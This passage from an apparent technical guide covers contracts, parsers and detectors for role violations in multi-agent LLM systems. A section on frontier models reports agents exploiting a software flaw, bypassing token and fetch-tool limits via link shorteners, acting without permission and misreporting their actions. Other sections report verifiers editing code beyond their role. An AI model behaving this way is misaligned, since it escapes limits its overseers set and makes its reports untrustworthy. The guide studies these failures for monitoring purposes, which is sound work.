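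An instruction to work independently is hard to test if one agent can see another's answer first. In a sample conversation from Cemri and colleagues, the Problem Solver finds that someone must mow a lawn 17 times to afford some clothes. The Coder then writes a program and predicts, before anyone has run it, that the result "should be 17, confirming Agent Problem Solvers solution". The Coder had already seen the answer, so the trace can't show that it worked independently. To make the rule testable, the system should withhold the first answer until the second agent has recorded its own.

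Independence doesn't remove the duty to use input either. Both agents must discuss their findings with the others afterwards, and the Verifier may not draw a conclusion until it has both solutions. In this system, neglect would mean failing to compare the two. Whoever writes a contract should choose one of these rules for each handoff:

| Rule for earlier work | What the agent may do | What counts as a breach |
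|---|---|---|
| Build on it | Use the result, and repeat a step only after giving a reason to doubt it | A new solution without such a reason |
| Check it | Recompute existing steps and test the answer | A complete new solution, or approval without a check |
| Solve independently | Work the whole problem before seeing the earlier result, then compare | Seeing the earlier result first, or making no comparison |

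### A contract for the reviewer

The reviewer of the household-expenses program should check earlier work and leave repairs to the coder, because nobody would check a repair the reviewer made. This is a design choice, but Chun and Ahmed instruct their reviewer to correct any issues it finds, so making the repair itself would comply with its role in their system.

The checking rule needs a limit. The reviewer has to work out some totals itself to know whether the program's totals are right, but if it does this for every month, it has more or less written the coder's program. The contract below lets the reviewer work out totals for two months. The number is arbitrary, but two neighbouring months should be enough to expose swapped dates, and labellers can easily tell whether the reviewer has exceeded the limit.

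The reviewer also needs an acceptable way to decline. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) defines a contract's acceptable outcomes to include qualified abstentions and escalations as well as solutions. Here, the script needs a third verdict, BLOCKED, which pauses the run so that a person can look at it.

The last decision is how strictly to enforce each rule. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes constraints that exist only in the prompt, those that code checks, and those that the model cannot break because it lacks the capability. Withholding write access from the reviewer puts the ban on editing files in the last group. The count of successful edits will then be zero even if the model tries to edit, so the log should also record refused attempts. The reviewer can still put a new program in its answer, so the role needs a separate clause to cover that.

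The script gives the reviewer the user's request, a numbered plan, the current program and the sample file. The reviewer can read all four and run Python in a scratch folder. BLOCKED ends the review, so clauses 3 to 5 apply only when the reviewer answers ACCEPT or REVISE.

| Clause | Rule | What shows a breach | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Missing input | If any of the four items is missing, answer BLOCKED and name it | ACCEPT or REVISE when the prompt and files lack an item | Role violation |
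| 2. Conflict | If the plan contradicts the request or the sample, answer BLOCKED and quote both passages | Notes that mention a conflict, and an answer that doesn't | Role violation |
| 3. Test run | Run the current program on the sample before the verdict | No such run after the program arrived | Role violation |
| 4. Use of the plan | Assess every numbered item in the plan, or give a reason for setting it aside | An item that the answer passes over | Input neglect |
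| 5. Verdict | ACCEPT if the program meets every item not set aside under clause 4, otherwise REVISE | ACCEPT beside an item marked "not met" | Role violation |
| 6. No edits | Leave the program and plan unchanged | A write to either file, or a refused attempt | Overstepping |
| 7. No replacement code | Describe the defect and the behaviour required, quoting only existing lines | New program code in the answer | Overstepping |
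| 8. Limited checking | Write tests, and compute expected totals for at most two months | Scratch work that totals three or more months | Overstepping, plus re-solving from scratch if the reviewer redoes the whole task and ignores the coder's program |
| 9. Permitted messages | Send only a verdict, assessments and reasons | A new design, or a task for another agent beyond the listed defects | Role violation, plus overstepping if it does the planner's job |
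| 10. Form | Put only ACCEPT, REVISE or BLOCKED on the first line. Then give each item's number, result and evidence, or the reason for BLOCKED | A first line the script can't read, or a missing part | Format violation |

Each trace should include the contract's version number and be judged by that version. A clause added later to close a gap applies only to future runs.

Clause 7 is likely to cause the most argument. Under it, a reviewer may write that the program must read the day before the month, but may not supply the corrected line of code. Many coders would welcome that line, and Xu and Tai's code verifier, which may not alter the program, has a field for suggested fixes. A team that wants suggested fixes should change clause 7 before labelling starts, because otherwise some labellers will enforce it and others won't.

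## Checking format and task limits

Clause 10 of the reviewer's contract, which fixes the format of the answer, is the easiest to enforce because a script can check it on every run. Clause 5 is harder because someone has to judge whether the program meets each item in the plan. Most tasks have both kinds of requirement, so running every check that can be scripted before anyone opens the trace saves a lot of reading.

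### What a program can check

Suppose the reviewer has to return its verdict as JSON, a common text format for structured data, with one field for the verdict and a list of assessed plan items. The script can run four checks in order:

1. Parse the answer. A missing bracket is enough to make it unreadable, and so is a friendly sentence before the first bracket.
2. Validate it against a schema, which lists the required fields, the type of each and the values allowed. An answer without a verdict fails, and so does the verdict "LOOKS GOOD".
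3. Compare it with the input. If $P$ is the set of item numbers in the plan and $R$ the set in the review, the reviewer has skipped the items in $P \setminus R$.
4. Compare it with the trace. If the reviewer quotes test output as evidence, the same text should appear in the tool results.

An answer can pass the first two checks and still be useless. In one run from the MAST collection, on a benchmark of simulated everyday apps called AppWorld, the task was to rate the songs in a user's Spotify playlists. The Spotify agent asked for an access token, and according to Cemri and colleagues, the password was used instead. A schema that only requires text in the token field would accept either a password or a token.

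An answer marker is a simpler device, a fixed phrase or symbol that lets the script find the answer, such as the box in MathChat. Every legitimate outcome needs a marked form, but MathChat had none for "this can't be solved". In one run, the problem left out how much ribbon a woman had for making bows. The assistant correctly replied that the problem could not be solved, but it put nothing in a box, so the user proxy told it to carry on and box the answer. That request appears three times in the published excerpt.

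The later three-agent prompts require the Verifier to box the word "None" when information is missing, but also to box only numerical values. A parser that accepts only numbers would reject the required "None".

Some limits on the task itself are just as easy to check. The user of the household-expenses program wanted a single file that uses only Python's standard library. A script can count the files, list the program's imports and compare them with the standard modules. Running the program on a machine with no third-party packages installed catches most of what that comparison misses.

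### Strict and lenient parsing

A strict parser accepts only the exact form the prompt specifies, while a lenient one searches the model's output for the answer. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) gives a lenient rule in full. In the study, pairs of small open-weight models played repeated games, each choosing A or B every round. The system prompt required a single letter and included a warning that any other answer would be invalid.

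The parser accepted more formats than the prompt allowed. It first deleted any text marked as the model's private reasoning. If only an A or a B remained, in upper or lower case, it took that letter as the move. Otherwise it took the first A or B that stood alone as a word. If there wasn't one, it entered B as the move and recorded an error.

The table applies this rule, a strict rule and a compromise to ten invented outputs. The compromise accepts extra text only if the output contains just one of the two letters as a separate word.

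| | Output | Exact letter | One letter only | First letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `B` | B | B | B |
| 2 | `a` | A | A | A |
| 3 | `B.` | Invalid | B | B |
| 4 | `**A**` | Invalid | A | A |
| 5 | `I choose B.` | Invalid | B | B |
| 6 | `A is tempting, but I choose B.` | Invalid | Invalid | A |
| 7 | `A safe choice is B.` | Invalid | Invalid | A |
| 8 | `Either A or B is fine.` | Invalid | Invalid | A |
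| 9 | `The first option.` | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid, entered as B |
| 10 | `I need more information.` | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid, entered as B |
| | Failures | 8 | 5 | 2 |

The failure rate is 80%, 50% or 20%, depending on the parser. The first-letter rule also misreads three outputs without recording an error. In row 6 it returns the option the model rejected, in row 7 it treats the English word "A" as a move, and in row 8 it returns a choice although the model made none.

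The right count depends on the question. Eight outputs disobeyed the prompt, but a person reading them would find a clear choice in all but rows 8 and 10, so only those two would stop the game. The first-letter rule also counts two failures, but this is a coincidence, because it flags rows 9 and 10. The compromise makes no errors on these outputs, but it would fail on "I won't choose A".

It is safest to save the raw outputs and run both a strict and a lenient parser on all of them. A person can then read the outputs on which the parsers disagree, here rows 3 to 8. Comparing two versions of an agent also requires using the same parser for both. A team that changed its prompt and loosened its parser at the same time could see its measured failure rate fall from 80% to 20% even if the model's outputs stayed the same.

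Checking the prompt can also reveal conflicting instructions. The prompt in the cheap-talk study tells players not to discuss their choice of action, then ends by asking them to reason through their decisions "step by step". A model that writes out its reasoning before the letter follows the second instruction but breaks the first. Vinay (2025) warns in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* that engineering teams often blame an unreliable model for problems caused by unresolved conflicts between instructions.

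### Counting invalid output separately

Accuracy alone can't separate answers outside MathChat's box from wrong ones, and this also distorts comparisons before and after a fix. Suppose a mathematics agent answers 100 problems and gets 80 right and 12 wrong, with 8 answers outside the box. Its score is the product of two rates:

$$P(\text{right}) = P(\text{readable}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{readable}) = 0.92 \times 0.87 = 0.80.$$

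A clearer prompt then gets the agent to put seven of the eight lost answers in the box, three of them right and four wrong. The agent is no better or worse at mathematics than before, but its score rises to 83%, while the share of right answers among the readable ones falls from 87% to 84% (83 of 99). To show that only the formatting changed, a report has to give right, wrong and invalid answers as three separate numbers.

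Replacing an invalid answer with a default is even riskier, because the default then looks like the agent's choice. Lorè and colleagues studied whether short, non-binding messages before each move made players switch less often between A and B. Their software replaced unreadable answers with B, so a player that had chosen A every round and then wrote something unreadable would appear to have switched. Because the software also recorded an error each time, they could leave the affected games out of the main analysis.

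There were 39 such games out of 19,200, with 41 unreadable moves and one empty message between them. Roughly one in 9,400 of the about 384,000 moves was unreadable. Falcon 3 7B produced 25 of the 42 errors, Granite 3.3 8B produced 16, Gemma 2 9B produced one and Qwen 2.5 7B produced none. Games with messages had 28 unreadable moves and games without them had 13, although players made the same number of moves in both.

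That imbalance could have distorted the comparison, because leaving out failures removes more from one side than from the other. Lorè and colleagues repeated the analysis with the default moves put back in. The reduction in switching due to messages changed only from 44.88 to 44.85 percentage points, and none of the 96 comparisons gained or lost statistical significance. Anyone who drops invalid runs can easily do the same check.

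A rate of one in 9,400 is impressive for such small models, but it is partly due to the lenient parser, which would have accepted rows 3 to 8 of the table as valid moves. The required format, a single letter, is also about as easy as a format can be.

The same prompt also limited players to 20 tokens (word fragments) per message, with a warning that longer messages would be cut off. The software had no such cut-off and accepted any message that wasn't empty, so an overlong message would break the prompt's rule without being counted among the 42 errors. A count of zero violations may only mean that no code checked for them.

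### Faults that appear one step later

Vinay points out that partial compliance, such as correct reasoning in the wrong format, may not surface until execution. The paper classifies 15 failure modes but doesn't measure how often this happens. Format errors can be missed because a person reading an answer mostly judges its content, while the next program depends on its format. If the household-expenses program prints correct totals under "March" and "April", a reviewer will probably be satisfied, but a charting script that expects the numbers 3 and 4 will crash.

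Validating each output as soon as an agent produces it links a failure to the agent that wrote the output. A log that records only the later crash attributes the failure to the wrong step.

An edit in a HyperAgent run on Flask, a Python framework for websites, shows the delay. The Editor reported that it had changed a method to accept a new parameter, `mode`. The Executor then ran a test, which failed because the method did not recognise `mode`, and concluded that nobody had applied the change. Comparing the file before and after the edit would have exposed the problem immediately, but reading the Editor's message would not have, because the patch it had drafted included the parameter.

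Vinay describes output that has valid syntax but breaks a rule of the application, so the software carries on with bad data instead of crashing. The swapped dates in the running example are one such case. 03/04 is a valid date whether the day or the month comes first, so no schema can catch the mistake. 13/04 is valid only with the day first, so the test file should include a date after the twelfth of the month.

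In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) sampled 385 faults from 13,602 bug reports and code changes in 40 open-source projects. The most frequent root cause, at 28.0%, was mismatched data schemas, where one component produces data in a different form from what the next expects. Changes in the outside software that a project depends on were second, at 21.9%. These are shares of reported faults, so they don't measure how often an agent breaks a format it was given.

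A failed parse may not be the agent's fault. In one AppWorld run, the Phone Agent had the required username format but didn't pass it to the Supervisor, whose logins kept failing. The Supervisor hadn't broken any format it had been given, and Cemri and colleagues labelled the run "information withholding".

A parse failure is a format violation if the agent's prompt stated the required format and the agent departed from it. If the prompt didn't state the format, the fault lies in the specification or the handoff. If the agent followed the stated format and the script still rejected the answer, the script has a bug.

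### Limits that need judgement

MAST's failure mode for disobeying the task specification (1.1), which makes up 11.8% of the failures in its data, also covers limits that no parser can check. In one example, a user asked ChatDev for the game Wordle, in which players guess a new five-letter word each day. ChatDev wrote a program with a fixed list of words. It used a fixed list again, and introduced new errors, when given a more explicit request that ruled out a fixed word bank and asked for a new random word every day.

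Only the second program clearly broke a stated limit, because the first request didn't rule out a list. Cemri and colleagues think the case shows that ChatDev's design interprets specifications poorly. They may be right, but this example alone can't show whether the problem comes from the design or the underlying model.

Code can do part of this checking. A search for a long list of five-letter words would have caught both programs. Running the game with the computer's clock set to several dates would not have helped, because a program can draw a different word from a fixed list every day. Neither test can determine whether a program that downloads a dictionary has a "fixed word bank", so someone has to decide what the user meant, preferably before the labelling starts. A limit such as "the program must not contain or come with a list of answers" is less ambiguous.

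Tests can also give false reassurance about a limit. In a chess program written by MetaGPT, the published part of the code worked out moves only for pawns and had a comment in place of the other pieces' rules. The tests for the knight, bishop, rook, queen and king each tried one legal move and checked that the program accepted it. A program that accepted every move would pass all five tests. A test of a limit needs at least one case that the program should refuse, such as a knight moving in a straight line.

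The errors in the MathChat runs are different, because the answers are correctly formatted and the arithmetic is right. For example, in the market problem mentioned earlier, John arrives with $10,000 and the question is how much he spent. The assistant correctly calculated $4,500 but then boxed 5500, the amount he had left.

In the other run, the question contained its own answer. Courtney reported an audience of 48, Kelly said this was 20% too high, and the task was to give the audience size according to Courtney. The assistant entered 48 in its code as Courtney's estimate, but then calculated a true audience of 40 and boxed the difference, 8.

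Cemri and colleagues labelled both runs as task derailment (2.3). You could argue for 1.1, since answering the question is the most basic requirement of any task. You can separate the two by marking 1.1 when the output attempts the right task but breaks a stated limit, and 2.3 when it completes a different task. By that rule, the Wordle program belongs under 1.1 and John's 5500 under 2.3.

These cases are easier to find if the answer must have two fields, the name of the quantity and its value. For example, "Money left: 5500" clearly doesn't answer a question about money spent. An agent could still copy the wording of the question and enter the wrong number.

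The cheap-talk study forbids players to disclose their choice of strategy in their messages, and this limit is harder to judge than any of the previous ones. In one of the study's experiments, Lorè and colleagues gave players a standard message stating that the partner intends to "pursue the mutually beneficial outcome this round". The message doesn't name A or B, but anyone who can read the payoff table will know which letter to expect. Labellers might disagree about whether such a message is a disclosure. Limits like this need written examples of what does and doesn't break them, whether a person or an LLM judge applies them.

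### Rates per limit and per run

Once each limit has its own label, there are two ways to express how well an agent complies. One is the share of limits it keeps, and the other is the share of runs in which it keeps all of them. They can differ a great deal. If a run has $k$ limits and the agent keeps each with probability $p$, independently of the others, it keeps all of them with probability $p^k$. For the reviewer's ten clauses and $p = 0.95$, this is

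$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

An agent that is under ten limits in each run and keeps 95% of them would break at least one limit in about 40% of runs if breaches were independent. Breaches are rarely independent, so the share of runs without a breach could be anywhere from 50%, if no two breaches fell in the same run, to 95%, if they all fell in the same runs. A compliance report should therefore give the rate per limit, the rate per run and the number of limits that applied.

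### Limits and the strongest models

Recent reports from two leading developers concern agents that go beyond what they are authorised to do, which is a harder problem than a missing bracket. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups examples of such behaviour by its Claude models into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
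- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages

In the last two categories, the model met a restriction and worked around it. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July and September. Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, so the limit no longer depends on the model choosing to comply and can't easily be bypassed.

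The link-shortening cases are especially relevant to automatic checking because a check that looks only at the form of a request can pass one whose effect the limit was meant to prevent. A count based on refused requests would then include the first attempt and miss the workaround that succeeded. The labeller needs to know what the limit was for and to read past the refusal to see what the agent did next.

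A case at OpenAI suggests that a more capable model doesn't always comply better. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would go ahead without asking the user for permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. A team that has measured one model's compliance should therefore measure again when it switches models, even if the new model is better at the work.

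Zeff also reports that the model wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken. An agent's closing statement that it stayed within its limits is therefore poor evidence that it did, so the label should be based on the record of tool calls.

A script can do part of this if the task states which actions need approval. For each such action in the trace, it can look for an earlier approval that covers the action and came from someone entitled to give it. A person then reviews any action without one. The script can't determine whether an ambiguous "go ahead" covered a particular action, so the approval message should name the action it permits.

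## Detecting that an agent has left its role

A tool log shows which actions an agent took, but many role violations don't appear in it. For example, a reviewer that pastes a corrected program into its answer has done the coder's job without using a forbidden tool. To find such cases, a detector has to compare what the agent wrote with its role. Researchers have tried four approaches, which need very different material.

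| Detector | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and an LLM judge | Role descriptions and messages | A label for each turn, or for everything an agent wrote |
| Role clarity score | Role descriptions, messages and a model that turns text into vectors | One number for the whole team |
| Probe on activations | Access to the model's internal values, and labelled examples for each role | A probability at every token |
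| Role-drift energy | Messages, a text encoder, examples of good behaviour and a written contract | One number for each turn |

### Rules and LLM judges

The detector that needs the least computation is a list of rules. In *Detecting and Repairing Role Drift in Multi-Agent Collaboration with Lightweight Protocols*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) make every agent declare its role, what it will deliver and what it needs from the others. Software checks that these fields are present and compares the words of the message with a list of actions that suit the role, which takes about 10 milliseconds per turn. If the form is right but the meaning is unclear, an LLM judge reads the role definition and the message and labels the message "aligned", "minor drift" or "major drift".

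A detector's F1 score is high only if it finds most violations and raises few false alarms. For actions outside an agent's role, the rules alone reached an F1 of 0.72, the judge alone 0.78 and the combination 0.89. Word lists make mistakes because a reviewer can use a coder's vocabulary in a good review comment, such as "The function should read the day first".

This judge sees only the agent's own role, so it can detect that a reviewer has strayed but not whose job the reviewer has taken. In *Mind Your Own Role*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give their judge, GPT-4o, the role descriptions of the whole team. It marks overstepping only if the agent does another role's work, not if the agent discusses or assesses that work or suggests what the other agent should do. In the prompt, they also warn the judge against relying on isolated words such as "code" or "test".

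That definition misses role violations that aren't overstepping, such as the planner deleting the sample file. To catch these as well as overstepping, the judge needs to check separately whether the turn breaks the agent's own specification and whether it does work that another agent's specification assigns.

Yang and colleagues labelled a sample of trajectories (everything one agent wrote for its part of the task) by hand, without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and agreed with it in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on the role. Agreement this high probably depends on the narrow definition. *Drift No More* (2026) used GPT-5.5 as its main judge, with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as a check, and told all three what each role was permitted to do. They disagreed mostly about agents that had done something helpful without the authority to do it. A stronger judge won't settle such cases if the role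 specification leaves them open.

### The role clarity score

A judge returns a label, but some uses, such as training a model, need a number that changes smoothly. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, compute one in four steps:

1. A language model turns each role description and each agent's collected messages into a vector, by averaging its internal values over all the tokens.
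2. For agent $i$ and role $j$, $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the agent's behaviour and the role description. It is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.
3. A softmax turns each agent's similarities into shares that add up to 1:
$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}.$$
The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the softmax exaggerates differences.
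4. If every agent matched only its own role, the shares would form the identity matrix $I$, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The score measures the distance from it:
$$M = P - I, \qquad C = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert M \rVert_F},$$
where $\lVert M \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose the coder's messages have a similarity of 0.8 to the coder's role and 0.6 to the reviewer's, while the reviewer's messages have 0.5 to the coder's role and 0.7 to the reviewer's own. At a temperature of 0.1,

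$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.88 & 0.12 \\ 0.12 & 0.88 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} -0.12 & 0.12 \\ 0.12 & -0.12 \end{pmatrix},$$

so $\lVert M \rVert_F \approx 0.24$ and $C \approx 0.81$. At a temperature of 1, the same similarities give shares of 0.55 and 0.45, a distance of 0.90 and a score of about 0.53. Nothing about the agents has changed, so two scores are comparable only if they use the same temperature.

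Scores are also comparable only between groups with the same number of agents. If the messages fit all $n$ roles equally well, the score is $1/(1+\sqrt{n-1})$, which is 0.5 for two agents, 0.33 for five and 0.25 for ten. A score of 0.5 for a pair therefore means that the similarities carry no information about who was doing which job.

The softmax also discards the absolute level of similarity between an agent and its role. Only the gap between similarities matters, so 0.3 and 0.1 give the same shares as 0.8 and 0.6, and an agent that has switched to something unrelated can keep its score. Averaging over all the tokens hides brief violations too, so one pasted function in a long and otherwise proper review will hardly change the vector.

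Zhou and colleagues tested the clarity score on the chief executive and chief product officer agents in ChatDev, using the SWE-Dev benchmark, in which agents add features to existing software. They trained the models on conversations without overstepping, then repeated the training with the clarity score as an added objective. Comparing the results of the two training runs shows how well the score tracks overstepping.

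| Model | Training | Tasks with overstepping | Clarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 46.4% | 0.533 |
| | Good examples | 10.6% | 0.521 |
| | Good examples and clarity | 8.4% | 0.908 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 43.4% | 0.501 |
| | Good examples | 0.0% | 0.530 |
| | Good examples and clarity | 0.2% | 0.853 |

With good examples alone, Llama stopped overstepping, but its score stayed close to 0.5, the no-information value. Qwen's overstepping dropped by more than three quarters, while its score fell slightly. The score rose substantially only when training optimised it directly.

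This may be because the model that writes the messages also turns them into vectors, and training changes that model while the role vectors stay fixed. So the score can rise because the model represents its messages differently, even if it writes much the same text. A separate encoder that training doesn't change would remove this problem. Until someone tries that, the clarity score is better seen as a training objective than as a detector.

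Yang and colleagues also report a "Role Clarity Score", but they compute it as the cosine similarity between an agent's messages and its own role, without a softmax or any comparison with the other roles. Their scores therefore aren't on the same scale as Zhou and colleagues'.

### A probe on the model's activations

Both methods so far work only after the agent has finished writing. Yang and colleagues look inside the model while it writes. They train a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to recognise overstepping from the model's activations, which are long lists of numbers computed for every token at each layer of the model.

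They first ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on 2,000 SWE-Dev tasks. For each role that often overstepped, they collected all the overstepping trajectories and an equal number of proper ones. They then fed the task, the role prompt and the trajectory back into the model and recorded the activation $h$ of the last token at one layer (the 18th for Qwen2.5 7B and the 22nd for Llama 3.1 8B). The probe computes

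$$D(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The result lies between 0 and 1 and serves as an estimate of the probability that the agent is overstepping.

The probe can warn that an agent is leaving its role while the agent is still writing, which a judge that reads finished messages cannot do. In one ChatDev run, the code reviewer listed its comments and then wrote out a new version of the program. The probe's estimate started to rise before the reviewer began writing the code.

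The probe needs the model's weights, so it won't work with a model that a company offers only through an online interface. It also needs a fair number of violations to learn from. ChatDev's chief technology officer overstepped in 1.2% of tasks, or about 24 of the 2,000, which is very few examples for a classifier with thousands of weights. The probe also learns the definition behind its labels, so if the judge overlooks some kind of overstepping, the probe probably will too.

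The probe's output is also easy to misread because half the training examples were violations, which are rarer in real use. Suppose a reviewer oversteps its role in 18.5% of its trajectories, and the probe is perfectly calibrated on the balanced examples. An output of 0.5 then corresponds to an 18.5% probability of a violation, and an output of 0.9 to about 67%. Anyone who uses the probe for counting should reset the threshold on a sample where violations are as common as in real use.

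One experiment suggests that the probe misses some violations. When Yang and colleagues corrected the activations in ChatDev only if the probe's output passed 0.5, 9.8% of tasks still contained overstepping. When they applied a correction at every token regardless of the probe, 5.9% did.

### Role-drift energy

Maliha and colleagues had no access to the models' internals, so they worked from the messages. Their measure combines a text encoder with role contracts that list required behaviours, prohibited behaviours and permitted kinds of message.

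The encoder turns a message and its context into a vector $z$ of length 1. Each role has its own region of the vector space, which they build from the role description and from examples of agents behaving properly in that role. A matrix $P$ picks out the part of $z$ inside the agent's own region, and $Q$ picks out the part inside the region that all the other roles span. Four terms follow:

- $D^{\text{out}} = \lVert (I-P)z \rVert^2$ is the part of the message outside the agent's own role.
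- $D^{\text{leak}} = \lVert Qz \rVert^2$ is the part inside other roles.
- $D^{\text{ling}}$ adds up a classifier's confidence that the message is of a kind the role may not send.
- $D^{\text{logic}}$ counts the prohibited behaviours that are present and the required ones that are missing.

Maliha and colleagues tuned the weights on validation data and arrived at

$$E = D^{\text{out}} + D^{\text{leak}} + 0.5\,D^{\text{ling}} + 0.75\,D^{\text{logic}}.$$

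The leak term adds to the energy when an agent's message falls within another agent's role. Suppose the reviewer's role is the first of three directions, the coder's role is the second, and the third belongs to nobody. The messages $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ are equally far outside the reviewer's role, with $D^{\text{out}} = 0.64$, but only the first leaks into the coder's role, which adds another 0.64. The energy therefore rises both when an agent does someone else's job and when it does nobody's job, but it rises more in the first case. The clarity score can miss the second case entirely.

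In a pilot, they labelled turns from two collaboration benchmarks by a fixed rubric and averaged the terms.

| Term | Stable turns | Drifted turns |
|---|---|---|
| Outside own role | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Inside other roles | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Forbidden kinds of message | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Contract breaches | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Energy | 0.36 | 1.47 |

The gap is large, but most of the drifted turns had no recorded contract breach. Each breach counts as 1, so an average of 0.31 means that at most 31% of those turns had one. Either the contracts didn't cover most of what the labellers saw as drift, or the software that checks messages against them missed it.

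The first two terms also had a correlation of 0.76, which Maliha and colleagues take as a sign that agents drift towards one another's roles rather than just wander. They may be right, but some of the correlation could come from how the terms are calculated. Every vector has length 1, so a message with a smaller component in its own role has more left over for the other roles.

The pilot averages can't be used directly as a threshold. On one of the two benchmarks, EntCollabBench, a team of twelve agents with ordinary role prompts had an average energy of 0.41, and a judge found 32.6% of its turns inconsistent with the agent's role. If those turns had averaged 1.47 and the rest 0.36, as in the pilot, the overall average would have been 0.72. Maliha and colleagues warn against treating the pilot values as limits for the benchmark figures.

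They did try using the energy as a trigger, rewriting only messages that scored above a threshold. A threshold of 0.35 selected 46.8% of turns. The judge had flagged only 32.6% when nothing corrected the agents, so at least 14% of all turns were probably false alarms. A threshold of 0.50 selected 24.7% of turns, but 14.9% of the messages that reached the other agents were still inconsistent with the role. Some of these had scored below the threshold, and for others the rewriting had presumably failed.

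### How often agents overstep

The published rates mostly come from ChatDev and MetaGPT running on small open models. SRDD, the second benchmark in the table, contains 1,200 short descriptions of programs to build.

| Source | System and model | Benchmark | Tasks with overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | ChatDev, Qwen2.5 7B | SWE-Dev | 46.4% |
| | ChatDev, Llama 3.1 8B | SWE-Dev | 43.4% |
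| | ChatDev, Qwen2.5 7B | SRDD | 81.3% |
| | ChatDev, Llama 3.1 8B | SRDD | 62.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | ChatDev, Qwen2.5 7B | SRDD | 42.7% |
| | MetaGPT, Llama 3.1 8B | SRDD | 25.3% |

Zhou and colleagues found nearly twice as much overstepping as Yang and colleagues with the same system, model and benchmark, even though they looked only at the two executives and Yang and colleagues also included the code reviewer. Much of the difference probably comes from what each group counted.

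The paper counts a task as overstepping if an agent breaches its role at least once in ten turns. It seems to detect breaches by looking for the marker that closes a ChatDev discussion, and it reports every rate twice, once for the correctly written marker and once for a looser match that also accepts the marker without its brackets. For untrained Qwen on SWE-Dev, the looser match raises the overstepping rate from 46.4% to 67.0%. The marker must therefore count as a breach, presumably when the wrong executive writes it, because accepting more versions of it would lower the rate if it were a sign of good behaviour.

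This count covers only the early closing that Cemri and colleagues labelled in ChatDev, and it is debatable whether that is a breach. It leaves out agents that do another agent's job, such as a chief executive agent that starts writing code. Formatting also affects the result, since training with the clarity objective reduced overstepping by 38 percentage points on the strict count and by 58 on the loose one.

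A rate per task also doesn't show how much overstepping varies between roles. In the 2,000 SWE-Dev tasks that Yang and colleagues ran with Qwen, ChatDev's chief executive overstepped in 35.7% of tasks, the product officer in 31.9% and the code reviewer in 18.5%. The technology officer, the programmer and the tester all stayed below 1.5%. In MetaGPT, the product manager (19.2%) and the project manager (15.7%) accounted for nearly all the overstepping. When time for reading traces is limited, it makes sense to start with the managers and reviewers.

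Newer models also overstep their roles. In *TeamBench*, a planner reads the requirements, an executor edits the code and a verifier approves the result. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted overstepping from tool use, so the count does not depend on a judge's opinion of the text. They ran the same 25 tasks with models from three families, twice each. In one version only the prompts separated the roles, and in another the operating system also blocked each agent from the others' tools and files. The verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times in at most 150 runs with prompts alone, and 72 times with the blocks in place.

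### Do overstepping tasks go worse because of it?

In ChatDev with Qwen2.5 7B, Yang and colleagues found that tasks in which an agent overstepped its role scored 20.75% lower for quality and took 86.24% longer than tasks without overstepping. The two groups of tasks may have differed from the start. A vague or difficult request, for example, could both confuse the agents about their roles and lead to a worse program.

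Run length alone would produce part of the pattern. If every message has a 5% chance of overstepping, a run of 10 messages has a 40% chance of containing at least one case and a run of 20 has a 64% chance. Long runs would therefore be more likely to fall in the overstepping group even if overstepping never delayed anything. Delays can also cause overstepping, for instance when a reviewer rewrites a program because the coder has already failed several times.

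Overstepping could plausibly do harm. Kim and colleagues suggest that a verifier can overwrite work that would otherwise have passed, and an agent that does another agent's job as well as its own needs more time. Experiments that reduce overstepping give a rough idea of how much of the 20.75% it explains.

If overstepping caused the whole difference in quality, the training by Zhou and colleagues should have raised average quality on SRDD by about 16%, because it cut Qwen's overstepping from 81.3% to 15.5% of tasks. Quality rose by only 2%, from 0.677 to 0.691. Yang and colleagues' correction to the model's activations cut overstepping from 42.7% to 7.8%, which should have raised quality by about 8%, but it rose by 11%. The two studies count overstepping differently, which may explain some of the shortfall in the first. The larger-than-predicted gain in the second suggests that the correction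 improved something besides role-keeping.

*TeamBench* offers a cleaner comparison because it used the same tasks and models with and without the tools blocked. Blocking them cut the verifiers' attempted edits by 72%, but the share of tasks solved did not differ significantly. This makes a large effect of takeovers on success less likely, at least for these tasks, but doesn't prove that takeovers are harmless. The blocks also changed what each agent could see, and one kind of overstepping partly replaced another, as cases of the executor doing the planning rose from 261 to 416.

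The quality score is also a weak measure of harm. Both ChatDev studies calculate it by averaging the share of code without placeholders, the share of programs that run, and the similarity between the program and the request. None of these shows whether the program does what the user wanted or whether an independent review was lost.

### Provoking violations with simulated users

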